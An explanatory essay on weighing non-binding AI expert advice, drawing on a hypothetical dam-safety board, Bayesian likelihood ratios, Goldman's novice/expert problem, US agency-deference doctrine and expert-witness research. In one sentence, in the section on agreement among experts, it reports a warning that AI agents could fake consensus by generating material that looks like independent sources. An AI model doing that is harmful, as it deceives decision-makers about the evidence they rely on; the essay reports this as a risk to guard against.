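# How much weight to give expert advice from AI systems

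## What does it mean to give AI advice weight without being bound by it?

Advice has persuasive weight when it influences a decision in proportion to the reasons for believing it and the recipient has no duty to follow it. Binding deference, by contrast, is a duty to accept another's answer, at least within set limits, whether or not one is persuaded. Lawyers know the idea of persuasive weight from *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 US Supreme Court decision about the views of government agencies. It matters for AI because AI systems now answer technical questions that the people asking cannot answer themselves and often cannot check. In such an exchange, the AI system is the advisor and is more capable than its audience on the question. The decision-maker is the person or body that receives the advice and is responsible for the decision.

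### The spillway gate

A hypothetical dam-safety board is responsible for a dam with a steel gate on its spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam. Some years ago, engineers certified the gate to withstand a flood of a certain size. An AI advisor now tells the board that the gate will fail in such a flood, and no one on the board can redo the analysis.

The board could ignore the advice and keep relying on the certificate, but the members cannot redo the engineers' analysis either, so they would only be choosing one expert they cannot check over another. The board could also treat the advisor's answer as final. Some philosophers defend a position close to this, called preemption, which holds that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons and not be added to them. Obeying the advisor would protect the board from its own weaker judgement, but not from an error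 by the advisor about this gate.

The remaining option is to weigh the advice. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes such advice as a contributory reason, which adds to the user's other reasons without replacing them. The certificate still counts, and so does anything the members know about the gate that the advisor did not take into account. Lange sees this as a case for human control that does not depend on moral or political values, because somebody has to notice when the advisor is working outside the field in which it has proved reliable, or when another good source disagrees.

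Because the advice is non-binding, the board may reject it. The board also decides how sure it needs to be before it spends money or lowers the water, and it answers for the result. It can cite the advice to explain a decision, but not to excuse it. If there are strong reasons to believe the advisor, a board that dismisses the warning makes a mistake, even though it breaks no rule. Public bodies were in this position well before AI. *Expertise and public policy*, a guide by Thomas and Buckmaster from the Australian Parliament's library, describes policy makers who must decide complex questions with significant public risks, and who rely more on experts while the public questions experts more than ever.

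### Technical claims and value judgements

An advisor's greater capability matters for technical claims about what is true or what would happen, such as "The gate will fail in a flood of the certified size." "The people downstream should not have to live with that risk" is a judgement about what is worth pursuing, and skill in structural analysis does not make an advisor good at such judgements. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a philosophy thesis, gives the example of a patient who accepts that a doctor is an expert but does not defer on treatment, because the treatment would change the patient's quality of life in a way that matters more to the patient than to the doctor.

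In practice, advice mixes forecasts with value judgments. "Unsafe" can mean that the gate would fail, or that the chance of failure is higher than anyone should tolerate. The arithmetic below uses only the first meaning. A recommendation to lower the reservoir this week contains both a forecast about the gate and a judgment about how much irrigation water is worth giving up to avoid a flood. The board has good reason to defer heavily on the forecast and much less on the water, but it can only do so if it asks for them separately.

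The person receiving advice should not rely on the AI to separate facts from value judgments. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that current models frequently mix established fact, inference, opinion and speculation. There is some evidence that models treat requests for advice differently from requests for facts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had simulated users challenge the answers of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. When users challenged advice, the models deferred to an outside expert or source in 28% of replies, compared with 6% for factual answers and 3% for explanations. This is weak evidence that models grasp the line between facts and values, though, because they often suggested seeing a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser, who would mostly be useful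 for further technical claims.

### How far should the warning move the board?

"In proportion to the reasons for believing it" can be made exact with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence. Its simplest version uses odds:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the advice is if the claim is true than if it is false. As a fictional example, suppose one in ten certified gates of this kind would fail in the certified flood. Before the board gets any advice, the odds that its gate is unsafe are 1 to 9. Suppose the advisor labels 90% of unsafe gates and 5% of safe gates "unsafe". The likelihood ratio of an "unsafe" label is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying 1 to 9 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% probability that the gate is unsafe.

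Counting the gates gives the same result. Of 1,000 such gates, 100 are unsafe, and the advisor flags 90 of them. The other 900 are safe, and it flags 45 of those. That makes 135 warnings, of which 90 are correct.

The probability is only 67%, lower than many people would expect from an advisor that catches nine unsafe gates in ten, because the ratio also depends on how often the advisor raises false alarms. If it raised them on 45% of safe gates, the ratio would drop to 2 and the probability to 18%, even with the same catch rate. If it raised them on 1%, the ratio would be 90 and the probability 91%. The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one gate in a hundred were unsafe, the original warning would raise the board's estimate to about 15%. A verdict of "safe" from the original advisor would lower the probability of failure from 10% to a little over 1%.

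Ignoring the advisor means treating its likelihood ratio as 1, so that its answer changes nothing, while obeying it means treating the ratio as so large that no other evidence could matter. Weighing its advice means using a ratio between the two. The board also needs more than the 67% to make a decision, because it still has to compare the cost of a needless repair with the damage from a failed gate, and that comparison depends partly on values.

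One weakness of the method is that the 90% and the 5% are averages over many gates, while the board has only one. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. Drawing on the philosopher Edward Craig, it adds that a good informant must be competent and must also give some detectable sign by which the inquirer can judge whether to rely on it. If the board's gate has an unusual design, the averages may be badly off, and the advisor's answer may look exactly the same as it would for an ordinary gate.

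### Goldman's novice/expert problem

The board has to estimate those two percentages, at least roughly, from outside the field. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), the starting point for most later work on the subject, calls this the novice/expert problem. The problem is whether people who remain novices can make justified judgements about which of two rival experts is more credible. The question goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The problem closely fits the dam board's situation, because the board's two experts, the engineers who certified the gate and the AI system, disagree.

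Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman concedes that novices usually lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion. Some statements in an expert's argument are "exoteric", meaning that anyone can assess them, but many are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice may still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons, and Goldman lists five possible sources: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by other experts (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

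He was writing about people, and for him an expert has a large fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system qualifies. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison with experts was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. The dam board can leave this dispute open, because even a smoke alarm, which has no expertise, has a likelihood ratio. The board needs to know how far each of the five sources still works when the expert is a machine.

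Arguments lose the most value as evidence of expertise when the adviser is an AI system. Goldman suggests that a novice who can seldom assess an expert's premises can still watch how experts handle objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more. He is wary of treating quickness and smoothness as signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. The inference hardly works for language models, the AI systems that produce text. DuVall observes that such a model can reply quickly to nearly any objection, whether or not the reply is true, whereas a human expert with no good answer will often fall silent. Lange similarly complains that AI systems do not show the hesitation and self-doubt that reveal when a person's position is weak.

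A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the experts are to some degree independent, as Goldman shows with the same likelihood ratio. When two experts both assert a claim, their combined ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the probability that the second expert agrees when the first is right, divided by the probability that the second agrees when the first is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who follows only 80% or 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Suppose the dam board consults another AI system with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first system's, a second "unsafe" raises the ratio from 18 to 324 and the probability of failure to 97%. If it merely reproduces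 the first system's answers, the probability stays at 67%.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that an opinion can sometimes add weight even if it isn't independent, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's algebra does hold when the second expert is no more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. But a board will find it hard to know when that is so, and AI makes it harder. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data toward similar objectives may converge in their behaviour, and that AI agents could create a false consensus by producing material that looks like several independent sources. When three AI systems give the same answer, the weight it deserves may therefore be closer to that of one opinion than of three.

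Appraisal by other experts works differently for an AI system than for a human expert. An engineer has a degree, a licence and colleagues, and Marchal and colleagues point out that human experts' credibility rests on such institutions, including peer review and penalties for intellectual dishonesty. AI systems have few equivalents, and Marchal and colleagues call for agreed thresholds of competence in each field before deployment. Until those exist, as DuVall notes, experts can approve an AI system only by checking its outputs. Those checks provide real evidence, but they require willing experts, and the board came to the advisor partly because it had no one who could do them.

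A person's interests and biases are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange concedes that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures on human experts, which might reduce conflicts of interest. DuVall counters that a model takes on biases from the human writing in its training data, and that its developer's interests can also shape its outputs. DuVall's view seems safer for a board to act on, because members can ask who pays an engineer but have no comparable way to find out which way a training process has biased an answer.

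Track records hold up best, and Goldman thought they might be the novice's best source of evidence anyway. They work because a statement can be esoteric at one time, so that only experts can judge it, and exoteric later, when anyone can. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things in advance must know something the rest of us don't, and we can establish that without having the knowledge ourselves. An AI system can build up this kind of record too, and it can answer a thousand old cases far faster than an engineer could. But DuVall stresses that competence does not carry over from one field to another, or from one model to the next, so the record has to belong to this advisor and this sort of question. Large floods are also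 rare, so a novice may have no way to check the claim about the gate until the gate fails.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use the five sources as Goldman hoped. Well-prepared debaters will outshine real experts unless the experts also debate well. Judging whether a consensus is independent enough takes detailed knowledge of the field, since scientists properly rely on one another all the time. Levy concludes that the five sources help people extend trust they have already placed well, but do little for those who don't know whom to trust. This is a serious objection to relying on argument and agreement, the two sources that AI has also weakened. It seems weaker where a novice can check an answer against something anyone can observe.

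### Four factors

A decision-maker with an AI advisor can estimate the likelihood ratio in four ways, which overlap with Goldman's list but suit a machine better.

Consistency is whether the advisor gives the same answer when the question is reworded or asked on another day, and whether its answers fit with one another. Stated reasoning is the explanation the advisor gives, which may not support the claim and which the board may not be able to follow. The track record is how often the advisor has been right on similar questions whose answers later became known. An independent check tests the claim in a way that doesn't depend on the advisor's honesty or competence, such as putting a measured load on the gate and seeing how far the steel bends.

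## How do courts weigh expert views that do not bind them?

Courts weighed expert opinions by their consistency and stated reasoning long before anyone applied these criteria to AI. The Supreme Court named both in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944), a dispute over overtime pay for time employees spent on call for fire alarms.

### The firemen of Fort Worth

Seven employees of Swift and Company's packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, worked days looking after fire equipment or running elevators. Three and a half to four nights a week, they also stayed in the company's fire hall, or within hailing distance of it, in case of an alarm. The hall was heated and had beds, a radio, and tables for pool and dominoes. Alarms were rare, and no fire broke out during this time. The company paid the men 50 cents, later 64, for each alarm they answered. They sued for about $77,000 in overtime, damages and legal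 fees. The trial court ruled that waiting in these conditions was not work, and the appeals court agreed.

Congress had left disputes of this kind to the courts, but it had also created an Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division, who could sue employers to stop violations of the wage law. He had published a bulletin explaining how he interpreted the law. In the lawsuit, one side wanted all the waiting time counted and the other wanted none of it counted. The Administrator thought the answer depended on how free an employee was to do as he liked, and for how many hours at a stretch. In his view, a woman who ran a small telephone exchange from her home and usually got several hours of unbroken sleep was not working all night. He would exclude the time the firemen spent sleeping and eating, which alarms had rarely interrupted, and count the rest, because nothing suggested that the men would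 have chosen to spend their evenings that way.

No statute specified how far courts should defer to the Administrator. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, held that the Administrator's opinions bound nobody, even in the cases they dealt with directly. But they deserved respect because they drew on more specialised experience and wider investigation than a court is likely to get from a single case. How much respect would depend on how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, whether its reasoning was valid, whether the opinion was consistent with earlier and later statements, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Because the trial court had wrongly assumed that waiting could never be work, the Court sent the case back without deciding whether the Administrator was right about the firemen.

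### What each factor is evidence of

Jackson listed his factors without explaining them. Thoroughness reduces the risk that the agency has overlooked something. For example, an official who has studied telephone operators, lumber-camp watchmen and oil-well pumpers is less likely to miss a complication than one who has studied only firemen. A court can see signs of that work even if it can't repeat it, but it learns little from them about whether the official drew the right conclusion.

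A court can assess an expert's claim directly by checking whether the reasoning is valid, but only as far as it can follow the argument. Checking the reasoning also helps the court judge the expert's competence, since a mistake in a step it understands is a reason to doubt the steps it doesn't.

Consistency suggests that an opinion comes from a settled understanding of the problem rather than the needs of the moment. Courts have shown near indifference to interpretations that an agency first put forward in a brief for the lawsuit at hand, as the Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001). But an agency can repeat the same mistake for decades, and it can change its mind because it has learned something.

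Consistency may also have served a purpose unrelated to accuracy. McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, argue that the 1944 decision was really about fairness to employers who had relied on the Administrator's guidance, in a field where a violation could bring prison or double damages. If this history is right, consistency mattered partly because employers could not safely rely on guidance that kept changing. A decision-maker who applies this factor to AI advice should therefore count consistency only as evidence of accuracy.

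The last factor is open-ended. By the time of Mead, courts were also considering how formal the agency's procedure was and how much more the agency knew than they did.

A factor is evidence of accuracy only if correct opinions have it more often than mistaken ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of an agency's correct opinions and 40% of its mistaken ones have stood unchanged for ten years. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a ten-year record doubles the odds that an opinion is correct. If 80% of the mistaken opinions had also stood for ten years, the record would not change the odds.

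### Chevron, Mead and Loper Bright

For forty years, Skidmore existed alongside a doctrine of binding deference. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had read to let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as a single source. As the Supreme Court later described it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chevron had two steps. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, and if so, Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the court would have read the statute differently. This deference applied even though the EPA had changed its reading over the years.

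The Court came to justify this by presuming that Congress, when it left a gap, wanted the agency to decide how to fill it. An agency could therefore win without showing that its reading was the most likely to be correct. McGinnis and Pillari describe the difference using two terms from the legal scholar Peter Strauss, "Chevron space" and "Skidmore weight". Within Chevron space, the agency's reasonable answer controls, while Skidmore weight only counts toward a conclusion and other considerations can outweigh it.

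Mead settled which agency opinions fell under which doctrine. The Mead Corporation imported day planners, which were ring binders with a calendar and room for notes. The US Customs Service let them in duty-free from 1989 until January 1993, when it classified them as bound diaries, subject to a 4% tariff. Its first letter gave little explanation, but after the company protested, Customs wrote a second, carefully reasoned letter that worked through two dictionary definitions of "diary". The company sued, and an appeals court gave the Customs ruling no deference.

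The Supreme Court rejected both extremes. Chevron did not apply, because 46 Customs offices issued 10,000 such letters a year and nothing suggested that Congress wanted each one to have the force of law. But Customs knew the detailed tariff schedule well, so its ruling could still deserve respect in proportion to its persuasiveness. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide how much respect it deserved.

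Loper Bright overruled Chevron, the binding doctrine, and left Skidmore in place. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that could make herring boats pay up to $710 a day for an onboard observer. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies act and how courts review them, requires courts to use their own judgement on questions of law. Courts may still seek help from an agency's interpretation, which can be especially useful if it dates from about the time of the statute and has not changed since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

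### Skidmore since 2024

Courts cited Loper Bright more than 400 times in its first six months (Craig, 2025, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*), but they have not agreed on how much of Skidmore remains. The justices have given them little help. The Loper Bright opinions cited Skidmore approvingly nine times, but the Court did not mention it by name in the following year, according to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court.

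Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) describes a split among the regional federal appeals courts (circuits). The Fourth Circuit has treated Skidmore as mandatory. In January 2025 it threw out a decision because the lower court had not examined how persuasive the Bureau of Prisons' reading of a sentencing law was. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), accepting an immigration board's rule on which thefts can lead to deportation. Law professor Michael Kagan objects that the court never worked out the best reading for itself, so Skidmore in effect replaced Chevron.

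A court that is unsure which interpretation is best can use an informed agency's opinion as evidence. The Fifth Circuit doubts that Skidmore makes any difference. It reasoned that an agency's interpretation needs no deference if it is the best one and deserves none if it is not. That reasoning works only if the court already knows which interpretation is best. By the same logic, the dam board could dismiss the AI system's warning as superfluous if the gate will fail and wrong if it will hold, even though the board doesn't know which will happen.

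The split reflects two readings of the test. An earlier article by Hickman and Krueger describes Skidmore as a sliding scale of deference, on which an agency's view gets more extra weight the more care, consistency and expertise the agency shows. On the other reading, the court exercises independent judgement and learns what it can from the agency. McGinnis and Pillari defend this second reading, which they call "educational", and say that an agency's argument should count only as far as it would persuade if anyone else had made it. Experts inside an agency have to explain their views to its political heads, so they can also explain them to a court.

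This is a reasonable demand for a court reading a statute, but a harder one for the dam board, which could listen to a full explanation of the stresses in the gate and still not know whether the gate was sound. The board needs a kind of persuasive weight somewhere between the two readings. It would give the advisor credit for evidence that it is usually right, even where the board can't follow its reasons, but not for its status. McGinnis and Pillari allow something similar for expert witnesses, whose credibility courts routinely assess (separate rules govern which experts a court may hear).

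The fullest count of outcomes comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, which has criticised Loper Bright. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examines 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after that ruling and counts a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's interpretation.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
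|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court found the best reading, using a Skidmore factor | 15 | 8 |
| The court found the best reading without one | 34 | 19 |

Agencies won 53% of the cases in which a court used a Skidmore factor and 56% of the comparable cases in which it did not. Goodwin and Holm conclude that the factors barely affect results. The sample is too small to establish that, since one more agency win among the 15 cases that used a factor would have reversed the order. Win rates are also the wrong measure of whether the factors work. A few courts used the factors against the agency, for instance because it had departed from its past practice, and a test that helped good interpretations and hurt bad ones could easily leave the overall win rate unchanged.

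Other observers see different trends. Jacobi and Mickel's *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* looks at the first seven months after Loper Bright, finds considerable support for agencies' readings and gives Skidmore a central role. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), by a lawyer who welcomes the end of Chevron, replies to Goodwin and Holm that most courts have not followed the Ninth Circuit and that a serious revival of Skidmore is unlikely.

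Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covered 1,558 agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when courts applied Chevron and 56% when they applied Skidmore. The choice of doctrine may explain this gap, but courts that already favoured the agency may also have been more willing to invoke Chevron, which would produce a gap even if the doctrine had no effect.

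A much larger study supports the same conclusion. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used language models to analyse about 500,000 published federal decisions since 1875 and found no consistent link between a period's deference doctrine and how often agencies won. He grants that a real effect could be hidden, because agencies may try bolder interpretations when they expect courts to defer. He suggests that courts don't have time to examine most cases from scratch, so they tend to go along with the agency whatever the doctrine. In the few cases they care about, he argues, any doctrine is flexible enough to allow the result they want. A board that receives hundreds of AI warnings a month would face the same time pressure, and its members might approve nearly all of them unread even if its rules made every warning advisory.

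### Is the test an "empty truism"?

Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter in Mead, called Skidmore "an empty truism and a trifling statement of the obvious", because of course a court should consider what well-informed experts think. He also argued that a test that looks at all the circumstances makes results hard to predict and, with so many ambiguous statutes in force, would lead to endless litigation. He preferred a simple rule under which courts accept any reasonable reading that is the agency's official position. Scalia (2014) said that his predictions about the harm Mead would do had been, if anything, not pessimistic enough.

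The majority answered that a simple rule based on the word "official" could give the force of law to thousands of Customs letters that contained little or no reasoning, and that Jackson's criteria were a better guide than such labels. The history of the case also counts against Scalia's view that the duty to weigh expert opinion is too obvious to need stating. An experienced appeals court had given the Customs ruling no weight at all, and the Supreme Court set that court's decision aside because the ruling might deserve some.

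Scalia's complaint about unpredictability is harder to answer. Customs' second letter was carefully reasoned, but it contradicted several years of the agency's own practice. Under Jackson's list, the reasoning counts for the letter and the contradiction counts against it, but the list doesn't rank the factors. McGinnis and Pillari, who share little of Scalia's enthusiasm for Chevron, also call the sliding-scale version unworkable because it depends on subjective balancing. A decision-maker with an AI advisor may be able to do better if there are old cases with known answers. The decision-maker can measure how often the advisor was wrong when it had changed its answer, and how often it was wrong when its explanation contained a visible mistake, and then base the weights on those error rates instead of on intuition.

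Scalia also argued that once a court has fixed the meaning of a statute under Skidmore, the agency can no longer change it. Advice from an AI system does not raise this problem, because a dam board that rejects a warning on Monday can accept it on Thursday if new measurements come in.

### Five questions about expertise

Skidmore concerns the meaning of statutes. For technical claims the closer legal parallel is the way courts review an agency's scientific findings, which they uphold unless the agency has been "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts are at their most deferential there, especially on statistics and modelling, because they presume that the agency has expertise and that they do not. Harvard EELP's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025), from the law school's environmental and energy law programme, argues that courts should now check the presumption. Its main example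 is the EPA's proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. The agency had announced staff losses of almost 23%, and the proposal drew on a report by five outside scientists whom the Secretary of Energy had chosen. The paper offers courts five questions:

1. Does the decision call for expertise? Agencies have a reason to present policy choices and legal arguments as science, because science gets more deference.
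2. Does the agency have the expertise? A court should not assume that the relevant specialists still work there.
3. Did the agency consult them? An agency may use outside work, but its own experts have to assess it.
4. If the agency departed from its experts' recommendations, did it have a scientific reason? Deference makes little sense if political appointees overruled the scientists.
5. Is the scientific process documented well enough for someone outside to trace it?

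None of these requires a court to settle the scientific question. They help the court judge whether the agency used the expertise it is known for in making this decision. The dam board also had to judge a single case from a general record, because it knew the advisor's average error rate but was deciding about only one gate.

### From agencies to AI advisors

The board could adapt the Harvard questions to its own situation. It would ask whether the disputed point is technical and whether this model has shown skill with spillway gates. It would also ask whether the system ran a structural analysis of this gate or answered from general patterns, and whether its conclusion matches any analysis it ran. It would want a record of the work that an outside engineer could follow. Jackson's factors need more care. Thoroughness was useful evidence in 1944 partly because investigation took officials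 time, but an AI system can write a long, careful-looking explanation in seconds. Only experiments can show how far an AI system's reasoning and consistency are evidence of its accuracy.

Courts give an agency's views some weight for reasons other than expertise. Writing for the Supreme Court, Jackson pointed out that the Administrator formed his views in the course of official duty, and that those views determined which employers the government would take to court. Employers would face conflicting standards if the courts and the Administrator disagreed, so Jackson wanted them to differ only for very good reasons. These reasons don't apply to an AI advisor, which has no statutory mandate and enforces nothing. The board should not give it extra weight out of habit because it is widely used or has an official-sounding name.

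Public accountability is only partly a matter of accuracy. Harvard EELP cites the observation that some courts seem to defer to an agency more because it reached its decision through an elaborate and somewhat democratic process than because of its scientific staff. An agency making a major rule usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to serious objections. This process gives the rule some legitimacy, which an AI system's answer lacks. It can also improve accuracy by giving critics a chance to find mistakes before the rule takes effect. The board could get some of the accuracy benefit by publishing the advisor's analysis and inviting engineers to criticize it.

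An agency's opinion also comes from an office headed by an identifiable person, whom legislators can question and a new government can replace. Usually no named individual has approved an AI system's answer about a particular gate. The law can also protect people who follow official advice. McGinnis and Pillari note that Congress made reliance on the Wage and Hour Division's guidance a complete defence for employers, even if a court later found the guidance invalid. The dam board could not count on such protection if it followed its AI advisor and the gate failed.

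The board also differs from a court in a way that favours the AI advisor. The Supreme Court ended Chevron partly because, in its view, courts and not agencies have special competence in resolving ambiguous statutes. The board has no special competence in steel, so it can't justify its independence as the Court did, by claiming to be the better expert. It should expect to defer on technical points far more often than a court defers on the meaning of a law.

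Jackson's list includes neither a track record nor an independent check, probably because only later court decisions can settle whether a reading of a statute was right. The board can look for both, because whether a steel gate holds doesn't depend on what anyone decides.

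## What can be learned from expert witnesses?

Courts regularly hear expert testimony on questions whose answers don't depend on the court's decision, such as whether a drug causes birth defects or whether a steel gate will hold. Jurors often know far less about these questions than the witness does. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether the testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it.

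### The court as gatekeeper

The Supreme Court set out the modern version of the first stage in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the older data. The lower courts refused to consider this testimony because a 1923 test required that scientists generally accept an expert's method.

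The Supreme Court replaced that test with a list of factors. A trial court should ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it. None of these is decisive alone. Skidmore's factors affect only how much an agency's view counts, whereas a court can use Daubert's to keep an expert from testifying at all. If shaky testimony passes the test, the other side can challenge it with cross-examination and its own evidence. When the Bendectin case went back, the appeals court excluded the families' experts again, partly because they had formed their opinions for the lawsuit rather than through independent research.

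Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now states the test as four conditions, which the law firm BLB&G (2026) summarises in much the same way. The side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
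- (d) the opinion applies those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

Condition (d) addresses the dam board's difficulty with averages, since a good method can still go wrong on an unusual gate.

The rule has included the words "more likely than not" only since 2023. The standard was older, but many courts and litigants had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, according to the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules. A court might say, for example, that the jury could decide whether an expert had enough data, which left jurors to do the court's screening as well as weigh the testimony.

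### Why have a threshold?

The case for an admissibility threshold is that juries may not recognise worthless expert evidence. A jury that did recognise it would seem not to need the threshold, because worthless evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and, under Bayes' rule, hearing it would only waste the jury's time.

Suppose the dam board consulted an AI system that flagged half of all gates as unsafe, whether they were sound or not. Its warning should leave the board's estimate at the original 10%. If the board mistook this system for the advisor with a ratio of 18, it would raise its estimate to 67%, although nine in ten of the gates the system flags would hold. Careful arithmetic would not help, because the board started with the wrong ratio. A threshold is therefore most useful to people who are bad at judging how much weight advice deserves.

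### How well do lay people judge experts?

Psychologists have studied this with mock jurors, who read or watch a fictional trial in which the researchers vary the quality of the expert evidence. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave 223 people eligible for jury service an account of a child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility. Some participants read about a sound study. Others read about one with no control group, one with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the outcome.

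The participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two. The flaws also did not affect how credible they found the child. A missing control group is probably the easiest of these flaws to notice, since a lay person only has to ask "compared with what?"

When people can't follow an expert's testimony, they rely on other cues, such as the expert's credentials. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made the plaintiff ill. They varied an expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was complex, and jurors who heard simple testimony relied mainly on what the expert said. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert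 Witness* (2016), Koehler and colleagues similarly found that mock jurors assessing forensic evidence relied more on the examiner's background and experience than on whether the technique had been scientifically tested.

Relying on credentials makes some sense, because qualified experts are right more often than unqualified ones. But it is a poor strategy for the dam board, which will find nearly any structural analysis complex and whose AI advisor has no degree or licence.

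In *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court assumed that cross-examination and opposing experts would expose bad science, but experiments only partly support this. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) varied whether a defence expert's research was sound and whether the prosecution called an expert in reply. Hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert, whether the research was sound or flawed. It made no difference whether the opposing expert explained what was wrong with the method. A useful reply would lead jurors to give less weight only to flawed testimony. Experiments with opposing AI systems test the same remedy on other kinds of question.

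Cross-examination worked better in Austin and Kovera's *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors about Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015). The effective questions were scientifically informed and directly addressed the missing control group, so someone had to know about that flaw beforehand. A dam board with no engineers would not know which question to ask its advisor.

Mock jurors usually read a shortened case, often decide alone, and know that nobody will go to prison. *Juries and Expert Evidence* (Vidmar and Diamond, 2001) drew on studies of real juries as well as simulations, and its conclusions were more favorable to jurors. It found that they generally examine expert testimony critically and compare it with the other evidence rather than simply defer to the witness. This is somewhat reassuring, but jurors who examine testimony critically can still miss a confound.

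Courts have trouble with scientific methods too. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most supported their role as gatekeepers of expert evidence, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or error rates. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study, and serious flaws in its design made little difference to their answers.

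A threshold therefore works only if somebody competent applies it. The dam board can't hire engineers to check every warning, but it could hire them once to decide whether a particular model is good enough to consult about steel gates. The members would then have to remember what the engineers had approved. Schweitzer and Saks (2009) describe a "gatekeeper effect", in which jurors find evidence more persuasive because they assume the court has already reviewed it. The board can't learn from approval alone whether the model's ratio is 2 or 90.

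### Experts and the side that hires them

Expert witnesses usually work for one of the parties. When opposing experts disagree, the reason may be that each lawyer shopped for a friendly expert, or that working for a side changes what an expert sees. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

In one experiment, researchers recruited more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, trained them on two standard instruments for assessing offenders, and led them to believe they were taking part in a real, paid consultation. They randomly assigned each expert to the prosecution or the defence. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer for that side and then scored the same four case files. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those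 who thought they were working for the defence.

The researchers had assigned experts to sides at random, so lawyers' choices could not explain the gap. It was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which relies more on the scorer's judgement, than on an instrument based mostly on facts such as age and earlier offences. Not every expert showed the bias, and those who did may well have believed they were being objective.

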